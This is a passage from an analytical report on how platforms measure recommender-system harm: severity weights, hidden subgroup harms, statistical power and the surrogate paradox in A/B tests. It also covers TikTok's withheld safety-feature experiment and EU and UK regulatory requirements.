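A weighted score multiplies the amount of each harm by a severity weight and adds up the results:

score = *w*_1 × *h*_1 + *w*_2 × *h*_2 + … + *w*_m × *h*_m,

where *h*_i is now the number of exposures in category *i* and *w*_i is its weight. Suppose two systems each make 10,000 recommendations, and a clickbait video has a weight of 1.

| | System A | System B |
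| --- | --- | --- |
| Clickbait videos | 200 | 100 |
| Self-harm videos | 10 | 20 |
| Score if self-harm has a weight of 2 | 220 | 140 |
| Score if self-harm has a weight of 15 | 350 | 400 |

System B is better at the lower weight and system A at the higher one, with a tie at a weight of 10. Publishing this break-even weight is more useful than publishing either score alone, because readers can then judge whether one self-harm video is worse than ten clickbait videos.

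Surveys can produce very different weights for harms from the same people, depending on the rating scale. In *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021) asked 1,696 Facebook users in eight countries about 66 types of harmful content. Participants rated how upsetting each type was on a five-point scale. They also said how much they would fine the person who posted it and how much Facebook should spend to remove it, with no upper limit. In the United States, child exploitation imagery was rated the worst type and "engagement abuse", such as clickbait, the mildest. The worst scored 1.9 times as high as the mildest on the five-point scale, but almost 15 times as high in money.

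Jiang and colleagues argue that the five-point scale conceals how much worse the most severe harms are. That seems right, but the 15-fold ratio isn't reliable either, because they rescaled each person's answers so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 550,000. If someone's lowest fine was $100 and their highest was $200, those become 0 and 550,000, and a twofold ratio becomes infinite. The five-point scale has a similar problem because it starts at 1. If "not at all upsetting" counted as 0, the ratio would be 2.5 instead of 1.9.

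People may agree on which harms are worse without agreeing on how much worse. *AI Harmonics* (2025) therefore proposes using only the order of harms, which is sometimes enough to compare two systems. For example, a system C that shows 5 self-harm videos and 203 clickbait videos has fewer self-harm videos than system A and fewer harmful videos in total, so it scores better under any weighting in which a self-harm video counts at least as much as a clickbait video. The order isn't enough to compare A with B, because A has fewer self-harm videos but more harmful videos overall.

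High weights on rare harms also make a score noisy. If the counts in the table came from random samples, B's lead of 80 points at the lower weight would be about four times its standard error. At the higher weight, A's lead of 50 points would be smaller than its standard error of 84, because the result would depend mostly on a difference of ten self-harm videos.

### How a falling total can hide growing harm

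Suppose a platform with 9,000 adult and 1,000 teenage users redesigns its recommender. The table shows everyone's harmful exposures in the months before and after the redesign.

| | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adults, clickbait | 162,000 | 108,000 | −33% |
| Adults, self-harm | 18,000 | 9,000 | −50% |
| Teenagers, clickbait | 16,000 | 10,000 | −38% |
| Teenagers, self-harm | 4,000 | 8,000 | +100% |
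| All clickbait | 178,000 | 118,000 | −34% |
| All self-harm | 22,000 | 17,000 | −23% |
| All adults | 180,000 | 117,000 | −35% |
| All teenagers | 20,000 | 18,000 | −10% |
| Total | 200,000 | 135,000 | −33% |

The total falls by a third, and results improve in both categories and both age groups. Yet the average teenager now sees eight self-harm videos a month instead of four. A report that gave results by category and by age, but not by both together, would show only improvements. Measures of concentration across users wouldn't reliably reveal the increase either.

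Severity weights don't solve this. If each self-harm video counts 15 times as much as a clickbait video, the score still falls by 27%. The redesign would look worse only if a self-harm video shown to a teenager had a weight of about 49, more than three times the weight of one shown to an adult.

Weights that depend on the user do exist in proposals for ranking. In *First, do no harm* (2026), an item's score is

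max(0, relevance − α × vulnerability × risk + β × vulnerability × therapeutic value),

where α and β set the strength of the two adjustments and the other quantities apart from relevance run from 0 to 1. With α = 1, a video with a relevance of 0.9, a risk of 0.8 and no therapeutic value keeps its score of 0.9 for someone who is stable. For someone in an extreme crisis, its score drops to 0.1. A harm measure could weight exposures in the same way, but the platform would first have to estimate each person's vulnerability, and errors in that estimate would carry over into the score.

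### What splitting the data costs

Reporting a separate figure for each category and group requires far more data. In the earlier example of 100 violations among 100,000 sampled views, the margin of error was about 20% of the estimate. If those violations fall evenly into ten categories, each category has ten, and its margin grows to about 60%. Splitting each category among five age groups leaves two violations per cell. Reviewers would need to check about 5 million views to estimate each of the 50 cells as precisely as the original total. Null results for individual categories, such as those in the 30-round YouTube experiment, are therefore weak evidence that nothing changed.

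Splitting the results also produces false alarms. With six categories, two surfaces and five age groups, a platform can make 60 comparisons between an old system and a new one. If the systems are identical and the comparisons are independent, about three will show a significant difference at the usual 5% level, and the chance of at least one is 95%. Someone who wants to show that the new system is harmful, or safe, can probably find a comparison that supports their case.

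The simplest correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.08% for each of the 60. The platform would then need about 2.2 times as many users to keep an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

Kovacs and colleagues tested whether the ten most common warnings in each dataset were associated with a work's popularity. Seven of the ten in each dataset had *p*-values below 0.005, which is the 5% level divided by ten. The paper doesn't describe this threshold as a correction for multiple tests, but it has the same effect. The association between hospital scenes and slightly higher film ratings had a *p*-value of 0.04, so it would have counted as a finding at the 5% level.

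Researchers can limit both problems by choosing a few main comparisons before they see the data and treating any others as ideas to test on new data. Lubin and colleagues also recommend oversampling the users most at risk and reporting separately on the heaviest users, such as the top 1% or 0.1% by time spent. If under-16s account for 5% of views, a random sample of 100,000 views would include about 5,000 of theirs. Sampling 100,000 views from under-16s would give 20 times as much data about them.

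### Minimum standards and the Pareto frontier

A minimum standard is a limit that no gain elsewhere can offset. In the redesign example, a requirement that teenagers' exposure to self-harm content not rise would rule out the new system, however much clickbait it removed. Minimum standards suit severe harms because few people would accept that enough small improvements make up for a serious injury.

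A standard has to state what counts as proof. If a platform passes whenever it finds "no significant increase", it can pass by collecting very little data. Requiring the upper end of the confidence interval to stay below the permitted limit is safer. When reviewers find no violations in *n* randomly chosen views, the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate is about 3/*n*. To show that the true rate is below one in 100,000, they would have to check about 300,000 views without finding any violations.

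Standards also give a platform no reason to improve once it has met them. If there are dozens of standards, even a harmless change will probably appear to breach one by chance. Standards work best for a short list of serious harms, with separate measures for everything else.

Another approach avoids weights by checking whether one system *dominates* another, meaning that it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of achievable results that no other achievable result dominates. Systems A and B from the earlier example don't dominate each other, so both could be on the frontier.

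Dominance is useful for ruling out bad systems, but it rarely identifies the better of two systems when there are many measures. If each system is equally likely to be better on each of *m* independent measures, the chance that one dominates the other is 1/2^(*m* − 1). That is 50% with two measures, 6% with five and 0.2% with ten. The frontier also includes useless systems, such as a platform that recommends nothing and so causes no harmful exposure through its recommendations.

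Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance*, measure how far a system is from a chosen point on the Pareto frontier. They study relevance to users and fairness to items, but the method could also apply to usefulness and harm. They tested 16 combinations of recommender and re-ranking method on six datasets, and the most relevant system was not the fairest on any of the datasets.

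Rampisela and colleagues compare three models in an illustration. The fairest has the highest average score, at 0.55 against 0.50 for a more balanced model, but the balanced model is much closer to the middle of the frontier, at a distance of 0.38 against 0.58. They conclude that the average is misleading, which is true only if the middle of the frontier is the goal. Users of their method still have to choose the target point, with a setting from 0 to 1.

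The frontier is also hard to calculate. Rampisela and colleagues approximate it using test data that show which items each user liked. Doing the same for harm would also require reliable harm labels. *MORL-A2C* (2026), which concerns the healthiness of recommendations, notes that methods for learning the whole frontier are typically infeasible for large catalogues. A platform can instead compare the versions of its recommender that it has already built. But if it has never built one that puts safety well ahead of engagement, the best trade-offs it finds may be far from the best possible.

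### Who should set the weights?

Any total that combines different kinds of harm depends on someone's choice of how much each kind counts. *A Framework of Severity for Harmful Content Online* (Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) points out that research and moderation already contain implicit priorities about which harms matter. An unweighted total also sets priorities, because it treats every item as equally bad.

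Platforms have the most data and can revise weights quickly. But they also have a financial reason to give low weights to harms that come with high engagement, so their weights need at least outside scrutiny.

Users don't have that conflict of interest, but they disagree about which harms are worse. In the survey by Jiang and colleagues, the ranks of self-injury images and of content that sexualises minors each differed by as many as 45 places out of 66 between countries. Each type of content received only about 100 ratings per country, so chance probably explains part of these gaps. Countries agreed more about the most and least severe types than about those in the middle. The University of Michigan's *More harm perceived globally regarding online harassment* (2023) likewise reports that every country in a study of harassment ranked non-consensual sharing of sexual photos as the most harmful,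 while people outside the United States considered insults more harmful than Americans did.

Letting each person choose their own weights would respect these differences. It makes sense for content such as gore or animal deaths, but less so for harassment, where the person who enjoys a post isn't the one it hurts. Jiang and colleagues also warn that ordinary users may overlook less obvious dangers, such as sales of prescription drugs.

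Experts might know more about those dangers, but they don't always agree either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), experts rated AI systems' answers about mental health. Their ratings differed more for suicide (an average deviation of 0.60 points) and self-harm (0.57) than for ADHD (0.46). The paper suggests that this reflects different tolerances for risk. If so, averaging the experts' scores would hide a disagreement about values.

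Regulators and courts can impose a decision on an unwilling company. Lubin and colleagues propose that courts appoint outside researchers to oversee what a platform measures after a judgment or settlement. They acknowledge that court cases centre on the parties, which gives the public and independent experts fewer opportunities to contribute.

Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025), in *De-centering the (Traditional) user*, set out a procedure for involving everyone a recommender affects. Their multistakeholder evaluation has four stages:

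1. Identify the stakeholders. Besides users and the platform, these include the people who provide the items, people affected by users' choices, and third parties such as regulators.
2. Ask each group what it values and turn the answers into specific goals.
3. Choose a metric for each goal, and check with the group that the metric reflects it.
4. If necessary, combine the metrics.

For a video platform, the first stage might add parents and the targets of abusive videos, who may never use the platform. The second might show that parents care most about what children see late at night, which a monthly average would miss.

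For the last stage, Burke and colleagues discuss weighted scores, constraints and distance from the Pareto frontier. They also suggest showing experts pairs of results and inferring the weights from their choices. For example, an expert who prefers a system that recommends ten clickbait videos to one that recommends a single self-harm video implies that the self-harm video is worse than the ten clickbait videos. Choosing between results is easier than naming a weight, but the weights still depend on which experts the platform asks.

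The procedure is a good way to find harms that engineers would overlook, but Burke and colleagues illustrate it only with hypothetical examples from music, education and recruitment. They also leave open who has the final say when groups disagree. Much of that disagreement would matter less if platforms published the separate measures, because users, researchers and regulators could then apply their own weights. A minimum standard, however, needs a single pass mark. Regulators seem better placed than platforms to set it, because a platform could always choose one it already meets.

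### Harm outside the score

Once a platform optimises for a score, the score can improve because harm has shifted to a kind the score leaves out. When a filter removes a video, the recommender shows the next one in its ranking instead. According to Lubin and colleagues, companies have acknowledged that "borderline" content, which breaks no rule, often gets more engagement and so may spread further. Suppose a filter removes 100 prohibited videos from someone's feed and 30 of the replacements are borderline dieting videos. The count of prohibited videos falls by 100, but the person sees only 70 fewer videos that might hurt them.

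Harm can also shift from the content people see to how much they use the platform. If a feed showed less harmful content but kept a teenager awake for an extra hour, every content measure would improve while their sleep got worse. Harm can also move between parts of a platform, for example if the feed is cleaned up and abusers switch to private messages.

A score based on views can miss the people a harm affects most, because it counts a view by the target of a post the same as a view by a stranger. If 30 strangers and the target would each see a humiliating post once, hiding it from the strangers removes 97% of the views, but the target still sees it.

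Direct evidence of how often harm moves in these ways seems to be scarce, partly because detecting it requires measuring what the score omits. The best safeguard is probably to keep some measures out of the optimisation. Lubin and colleagues propose that platforms and outside researchers ask users many of the same questions about their experiences and compare the answers with the platform's content metrics. If the official score falls by half but users report as many bad experiences as before, the harm may have moved. But surveys are less sensitive to small changes than content metrics, so a modest real improvement could produce the same pattern.

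## Can short tests predict long-term harm?

However a platform measures harm, it usually has only a week or two of data when it decides whether to change its recommender. The data come from an A/B test, in which the platform randomly assigns some users to a new version, leaves the others on the current one and compares the groups. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference between large groups is probably due to the change.

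*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the views of 26 specialists from 15 platforms and four universities on what short tests can predict. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, typically lasting three days to three months. A standard task is to use seven days of clicks, likes and return visits to predict the number of daily users six months later. Predicting harm is harder, because a platform's logs record return visits but not distress or lost sleep.

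### Why early results can mislead

People often respond to a change because it is new. When Pinterest tested badges, daily users rose by 7% at first, but the long-run gain was 2.5%. The effect of a safety feature could fade in the same way if teenagers read a warning the first few times and then learn to tap past it.

Other effects grow because people need time to learn what the new version is like. When Bing deliberately made its search results worse, users put more effort into rewording their queries, so an early count of searches could have made the worse version look better. Users came back less often only as they gradually lost confidence. According to Sigerson and colleagues, the effect of a ranking change on daily social media use takes about a month to reach half its eventual size. If the effect grows along a smooth exponential curve, a seven-day test captures about 15% of the eventual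 effect and a 14-day test about 28%.

Preference drift can reverse the result of a short test. In the earlier example with cooking and dieting videos, the dieting recommendations looked slightly safer after two rounds but worse after three, so a platform that stopped testing after two rounds would have picked the wrong policy.

Average exposure can also fall because the people a system harms stop using it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users each see 50 harmful videos a week, and the other 900 each see two. The average is 6.8 per user. If half of the heavily exposed users quit, the average among those who remain falls by a third, to 4.5, even though the recommender shows each of them as many harmful videos as before. Counting the people who left as seeing none lowers the average further, to 4.3. A platform therefore needs to report how many people left each group, and ideally survey some of those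 who left.

Short tests also often miss people who rarely visit. Someone with a 1-in-30 chance of opening the app each day has a 21% chance of appearing in a seven-day test, while a daily user is certain to appear. If people now visit rarely because the feed upset them, the test will underrepresent them.

### How often do results reverse?

Most of the workshop's specialists thought that changes rarely help in the short run and hurt in the long run, or the reverse. Microsoft's researchers, for example, could not find an experiment in which a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction. The specialists also suspected that reversals are overrepresented in publications because they are more interesting.

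But one of the three areas where they considered reversals more common was changes to signals of content quality, and many safety measures are of this kind. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, and Sigerson and colleagues describe these cases:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook removed some quality terms from the ranking, including those against clickbait | About 0.4% more posts viewed after one month | Less activity overall after two years |
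| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | 0.5% less watch time after three weeks | More watch time than the holdout group after three months |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent at first | More time spent after a year |

In all three cases, the version with better content looked worse for the business in the early results. A platform that relied on those results would have rejected changes that improved the content and later helped the business. These are selected cases, so they don't show how often this happens.

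The best systematic evidence comes from Netflix. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) covers 1,098 versions of Netflix's recommender from 200 A/B tests, using the first 14 days of data to predict each version's effect over 63 days. It reports that these predictions led to the same statistical conclusion as the measured 63-day results about 95% of the time. No version that looked good enough to launch after 14 days had significantly harmed the metric after 63.

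That agreement rate is less impressive than it sounds. The 63-day data showed no significant effect for about 79% of the versions, so predicting "no effect" every time would have been right 79% of the time. The 14-day method gave "no effect" for about 86.5%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 7.5% of versions, which limits agreement to 92.5%. The 63-day average also includes the first 14 days, so the two results partly rely on the same data.

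The 14-day method found 65% of the versions that succeeded over 63 days. As Zhang and colleagues point out, Netflix can make up for the improvements it misses by running more short tests. But if a safety test missed a third of the dangerous changes, the company would release them to everyone.

### Predicting the outcome from early measurements

The Netflix method is a simple version of the surrogate index, which Athey, Chetty and colleagues developed for outcomes that take years to appear (*The Surrogate Index*, 2025). A surrogate is an early measurement used to predict a later outcome, as when cancer researchers use tumour size to predict survival. The surrogate index combines several surrogates and needs two datasets. One comes from the experiment and records who got the change and each user's early measurements. The other, often of past users, records the same early measurements and the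 later outcome.

From the second dataset, researchers estimate

index(*S*, *X*) = average long-term outcome among people with early measurements *S* and background *X*,

where the background covers things the change can't affect, such as age. They then calculate the index for everyone in the experiment:

predicted long-term effect = average index in the changed group − average index in the control group.

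If the relationships are straight lines and assignment is random, this simplifies to

predicted long-term effect = *b*_1 × *e*_1 + *b*_2 × *e*_2 + … ,

where *e*_1 is the change's effect on the first surrogate and *b*_1 is how much the outcome rises with each unit of that surrogate in the second dataset.

The prediction is correct under three assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness:** people in the two groups of the experiment are comparable, apart from differences in background that the researchers adjust for. Random assignment ensures this.
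- **Surrogacy:** once researchers know the early measurements and background, knowing who got the change tells them nothing more about the outcome. This fails if the change also works through something they didn't measure.
- **Comparability:** the same early measurements and background predict the same outcome in both datasets.

Athey and colleagues show that the assumptions can't be tested jointly with these two datasets alone, because neither contains both the change and the later outcome. They tested the method on a Californian job-training programme whose nine-year results were already known. Six quarters of data on earnings, employment and benefits were enough to closely predict the long-run effect at one site, and the standard errors for employment were 35% smaller. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a surrogate index produced estimates indistinguishable from those based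 on actual revenue over 18 months.

In both cases, the outcome was a later version of something the researchers could measure early. Sigerson and colleagues report that a metric's early value is often hard to beat as a predictor of its later value, but that it predicts poorly when the outcome is a rare, one-time event, as many serious harms are. A platform can't use the first week's eating-disorder diagnoses to predict the next year's if there are almost none in the first week.

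### How a good prediction can have the wrong sign

Suppose a platform tests a filter against videos that make teenagers feel worse, and wants to predict the filter's effect on a distress score after six months. The filter cuts harmful exposure by two videos a day. In past data, each daily harmful video is associated with two more points of distress, so the index predicts a fall of four points. But the filter also makes the feed more pleasant, so users stay 20 minutes longer each night. Each extra minute reduces their sleep and adds 0.25 points of distress. The index doesn't include this five-point increase because it doesn't record session length.

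| | Effect of the filter | Distress per unit | Change in distress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful videos per day (in the index) | −2 | 2 points | −4 |
| Minutes per night (not in the index) | +20 | 0.25 points | +5 |
| Actual result | | | +1 |

Distress rises even though the filter works as designed and the index is accurate about exposure. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. Adding session length to the index would fix the prediction here, but the platform would have to know in advance that session length mattered. It would also need a good estimate of the harm per minute, because the change in distress switches sign at 0.2 points per minute.

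Athey and colleagues give a similar example from advertising. Clicks on informative advertisements may predict purchases, but a clickbait advertisement gets clicks without making anyone want the product. Also measuring how long people spend on the seller's website would reduce the error.

The estimate of two points per video could also be wrong. If distressed teenagers see more harmful videos because they are distressed, past data will exaggerate each video's effect. If the true figure is one point, the filter prevents only two points of distress, and distress rises by three points overall. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that this kind of hidden common cause can invalidate a surrogate index even when the early measurements capture the change's full effect. Statisticians have proposed corrections, including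 one in *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026), but these replace one set of assumptions with another.

A platform can avoid much of this problem by learning the relationship from past experiments, looking at changes that reduced exposure in the first week and checking how distress changed after a year. The workshop's specialists preferred this approach, but it requires at least as many long experiments as there are surrogates in the index, and few platforms have enough. Platforms also tend to stop tests with very bad early results, which leaves the least long-term evidence about the changes that are most important to detect.

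Chance can also create a false relationship between early and late effects across experiments. If the group that receives a change happens to include more distressed teenagers, who also watch more harmful videos, the experiment will show higher exposure and higher distress even if the change did nothing. Researchers can prevent this by randomly splitting each experiment's users in half, then measuring the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other.

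### Keeping some users on the old system

Instead of predicting a change's long-term effect, a platform can wait and measure it by keeping a group of users, called a holdout, on the old system. Collis explains in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that Facebook also keeps a holdout group that gets none of its experimental changes, to measure their combined effect.

Google made an influential early case for longer measurement. In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) warned that the effect seen during a test doesn't always predict the effect after users have changed their behaviour in response. Their team studied "ads blindness" and "ads sightedness", which are changes in how willing people are to interact with advertisements on Google's results page (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015, *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*). Showing more advertisements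 raises revenue at first, but it lowers their average quality and people learn to ignore them. According to the blogger glinden (2022), in *Focus on the Long-term*, Google found that showing fewer earned more in the long run, and halved advertising on mobile devices.

Platforms could look for learned behaviour in safety tests too, by giving both groups the same feed at the end. If people who spent six months with a filter still skip harmful videos that the others watch, the filter has probably changed their habits.

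In *Better Feeds* (2025), the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, recommends that platforms use long-term holdouts to assess how design changes affect users, and publish the results. The institute argues that a platform judging each change by short-term engagement can make many decisions that each look good but together serve users badly. A holdout from all those changes would measure their combined effect, although it couldn't identify which change was responsible.

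In a long holdout, engineers have to maintain an old version for months, and the users in it miss any improvements. The comparison can also become less clear over time, because platforms keep revising the new version and recommenders keep learning from new data. If the old system trains on data from users of the new one, it will gradually stop behaving as it originally did.

How large and how long a holdout must be depends on the outcome being measured. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes can alter how often users say they have bad experiences such as harassment, but seldom change well-being or satisfaction enough for a typical experiment to detect. Self-reported experiences are therefore a more practical outcome than general well-being.

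Detecting rare harms requires much larger groups. Suppose one user in 1,000 suffers a serious harm each year, and a safety feature would prevent a fifth of these cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a platform would need to withhold the feature from about 200,000 people for a year while everyone else has it. A one-week test would need about 10 million people without the feature, because so few cases occur in a week. The total time users spend without the feature is about the same in both tests, but only the longer one can detect harm that takes months to build up.

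### Does safety cost engagement?

Platforms also run these tests to find out how safety measures affect their business, and the results vary. Facebook's trial of downranking borderline nudity raised engagement by up to 2%. But when Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues used a browser extension to hide toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks, people with the filter spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements (*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, 2025).

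That is good evidence of a negative short-term effect. But when YouTube downranked tabloid-style videos, watch time was down at three weeks and had recovered by three months, so a six-week experiment may be too short to show whether the effect lasts. Unlike YouTube, Facebook chose people whose feeds were already full of borderline videos, and some of them may simply have been tired of these videos.

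Engagement is also a poor guide to what people want. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Milli and colleagues compared the tweets Twitter's algorithm chose for users with those in a chronological feed. The algorithm's tweets were angrier and more hostile to political opponents, and users did not prefer the political tweets it picked. A safety test that treats lost clicks as lost value would count removing such tweets as a loss, even for people who would rather not see them.

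A change can reduce exposure partly by reducing use, as in Kalra's experiment in India. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study of Twitter users whom the company had kept on a chronological feed since 2016. These users saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users, but the share that was "marginally abusive" was about 8% higher. Together, these figures imply that they saw about a third fewer marginally abusive posts in total (0.62 × 1.08 ≈ 0.67). The drop in use also made the chronological feed much worse for Twitter's business.

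When a tool is meant to limit use, a small effect on engagement is a sign that the tool failed. TikTok tested a prompt that appeared by default after 60 minutes of use in a day. According to OPB's *Shocking revelations about teens in redacted TikTok documents* (2024), average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. One project manager described the feature's aim as "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage".

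### The TikTok experiment

In 2021 TikTok changed its algorithm to break up long runs of similar videos, such as videos about sadness or extreme dieting. Many of these videos broke no rule individually, but watching many of them could cause cumulative harm. That December the company announced that it was testing ways to avoid such clusters. It did not say that it was withholding the change from about 10% of its US users, roughly 15 million people.

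Bloomberg revealed the control group in August 2026, from a confidential document that TikTok had handed over in litigation. *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment*, by Bloomberg reporter Carville (2026), quotes the document as describing the decision as "a delicate balance across safety and the ability to measure impact" on daily active users and other core metrics. The test ran for up to a year, according to The Next Web's *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's report.

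In January 2022, TikTok's system randomly selected a 16-year-old boy from New York for the control group. He died by suicide the next month. In March 2023, after Bloomberg Businessweek asked about teenagers' safety, the company reviewed the 7,563 videos he had seen in his last two weeks, an average of 540 a day. It found that 73% had themes such as sadness or personal struggles but were within its rules, and almost 10% broke its rules against normalising suicide or self-harm, as Reddick (2026) reports in *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users*.

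Prevalence would not have counted the roughly 5,500 sad but permitted videos, even though the withheld change was designed largely for them. The review states that the company's protections against feeds of such videos "did not take effect on this user by design".

The review is strong evidence of what TikTok showed him, but it can't establish what caused his death or what he would have seen with the protection on. In any group of 15 million people, some will die by suicide during a year whatever an app does. Because users were assigned at random, comparing exposure and harm between the control group and everyone else would be a much better test. TikTok has not published such a comparison. In a U.S. Senate (2026) letter, Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal ask for it, along with the number of minors in each group, every metric the company used and any risk assessment it made beforehand.

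TikTok told Bloomberg that it was "deeply committed to the safety and well-being of users" and that it invested heavily in detecting and removing content that breaks its rules. It said the test was routine and that it had since refined its testing.

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued TikTok in October 2024, accusing it of designing addictive features for young users and misleading the public about safety, according to New York Supreme Court's *People v. TikTok Inc* (2026). An amended complaint, unsealed in October 2026, added allegations about the experiment. It says users in such tests got "an experience that TikTok has made less safe by design", as Bloomberg's journalists report in Claims Journal's *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (2026). TikTok confirmed in a court filing that its tests may leave some users with "the original experience", but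 denied that this makes the platform less safe for them.

The two sides use different baselines. One compares the control group's feed with the feed everyone had before the change, and by that measure TikTok made nobody's feed worse. The other compares the control group with the other 90% of users at the time, who had a protection that TikTok had already built and released. The second comparison seems more relevant to what TikTok owed the control group, because it could have given them the protection at any time.

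### When is it acceptable to withhold a safety feature?

Safety features can fail or backfire, and a platform that launches one for everyone at once may never find out. A ban on holdouts could therefore leave users less protected, even if they have more safety features. The former TikTok safety manager who criticised this experiment to Bloomberg said that the control group was too large, and that the company should have excluded minors and content such as suicide videos. He didn't object to A/B tests in general.

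Medical researchers face the same problem, and generally accept withholding a treatment only while experts are unsure whether it is better. The company document suggests that TikTok's doubts were at least partly about how the protection would affect use of the app. If the company already believed that the protection made people safer, it left the control group at greater risk to measure that effect. If it was also unsure whether the protection worked, the test is easier to defend, but then the company should have made harm a main outcome and acted on what it found.

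The size of the group is hard to justify on either account. If half of TikTok's users open the app on a given day, a 10% control group could reliably detect a change of about 0.04 percentage points in that share, and a 1% group could detect a change of about 0.11 points. Using the larger group added 13.5 million people and made an already precise measure of usage about three times as precise. For the rare harm in the earlier example, a year-long holdout would need only about 200,000 people.

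TikTok's internal review recommended a control group of under 1% and a limit of seven days. It noted that even 1% would leave at least 1.8 million US users without the update. Withholding the update from 1.8 million people for a week, rather than from 15 million for a year, would cut the total time without protection more than 400-fold. But it would also make the test nearly useless for studying cumulative harm, because a week is too short for such harm to build up and 1.8 million people is well below the 10 million that a one-week test of the rare harm would need. The recommendation suits a company that wants to measure usage with less risk. Testing a smaller group for longer would be better for learning about long-term harm, provided that the test has strict stopping rules.

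A stopping rule can apply to individuals. The platform sets a limit on exposure and gives the protection to anyone who crosses it. One possible limit is 25% of a week's viewing, the level Facebook used to select people for its nudity trial. If the boy in New York watched the same number of videos in each of his last two weeks, at least 46% of those in the first week must have been sad, so he would have crossed that limit by the end of that week. A daily limit would have triggered the protection sooner. Moving people out in this way need not invalidate the experiment, because the platform can compare how many people in each group reach the limit.

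Another rule can stop the whole test if the control group does clearly worse. If the protection had no effect, checking every week for a year at the usual 5% significance level would produce a false alarm about a third of the time. Drug trials use stricter thresholds to prevent this. For a safety feature that is ready to launch, a false alarm only gives everyone the feature early, so a looser threshold seems reasonable.

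Excluding minors from a test protects them from its risks but leaves the platform without evidence about the people it most wants to protect, and results from adults may not apply to them. A platform could instead give all minors the existing protection and randomly assign some of them a stronger version. No minor would lose that existing protection, but the test would measure only the effect of the extra protection.

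Asking for consent would change who takes part, since people with the most harmful feeds might refuse. Those who agree might also watch differently because they know about the test. But recruiting enough people would be manageable, since 200,000 volunteers would be about one in 750 of TikTok's US users at the time. A platform could also ask people to join a general testing programme without telling them which version they have.

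New York's complaint describes another set of tests that would fail even a weak standard of consent. *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* (Novak Jones, 2026, Reuters) reports the state's claim that in 2023 TikTok gave thousands of people, including teenagers, a version of its "Algo Refresh" tool that did nothing. The state says these users believed they had reset their recommendations. TikTok allegedly compared their time on the site and advertising revenue with those of users who had the working tool. The company has broadly denied New York's allegations and says that, like most companies, it regularly tests new features.

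These tests involved far fewer people than the 2021 experiment, but if the allegations are true, they are harder to defend. Someone who presses a button to escape a harmful feed has made clear what they want, and may stop looking for other help if they think the button has worked. According to the complaint, a product manager objected at the time that the tool was about transparency and control, and that "a placebo group completely conflicts with that".

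## What do laws and court settlements require platforms to measure?

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), the UK's Online Safety Act and Meta's 2026 settlement with US states all require platforms to protect children. None of them requires platforms to publish the kind of comparison that TikTok hasn't released. They also don't appear to limit how much harmful content a platform may show one person over several weeks, or to prescribe a way of adding up that exposure.

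| | EU: DSA risk assessments | EU: 2025 guidelines on minors | UK: Online Safety Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User group | All users, with minors as a specific concern | Minors | Children, by age group |
| What to assess | "Systemic risks", including those from recommenders | Risks to minors, including repeated exposure | Risk from each kind of harmful content, including cumulative harm |
| How often | Yearly, and before risky new features | At least yearly | Yearly under the regulator's guidance, and before significant changes |
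| Required metric for one person's exposure | None | None | None |
| Who checks | Auditors hired by the platform, and the European Commission | The Commission and national regulators | Ofcom |
| Left to the platform | The metric, and how to show that a measure works | How many repeats are too many | How to measure the risk |

### The European rules

The DSA's duties on systemic risk apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *Measuring Risk II* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) summarises the four areas these platforms must assess: illegal content, fundamental rights, elections and public security, and public health and minors, including mental wellbeing. Platforms must then adopt "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks they find.

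It's hard to show that a mitigation is effective without measuring something, but the law lets the platform choose what to measure. The law is much more specific about moderation. Platforms have to publish how many notices about illegal content they receive, the median time they take to act on them, and indicators of how often their automated moderation makes mistakes. Like YouTube's early removal counts, these figures describe the platform's work, not what users saw.

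YouTube's 2025 assessment lists break reminders, bedtime reminders and recommender safeguards. Chapman and Steinberg found that it gives no data on how many people use them or whether they reduce risk. YouTube may not have had all of those data. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *New KGI Report Finds US Litigation Reveals Gaps*, YouTube teams acknowledged internally in 2025 that they "don't know if" the break and bedtime reminders work, because they hadn't looked into it closely.

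Outside checks haven't filled the gap so far. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) points out that neither TikTok's risk assessment nor the audit considered whether the platform's screen-time tools were effective. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, must report on best practices. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticises the board's first report for listing measures without evaluating whether they work.

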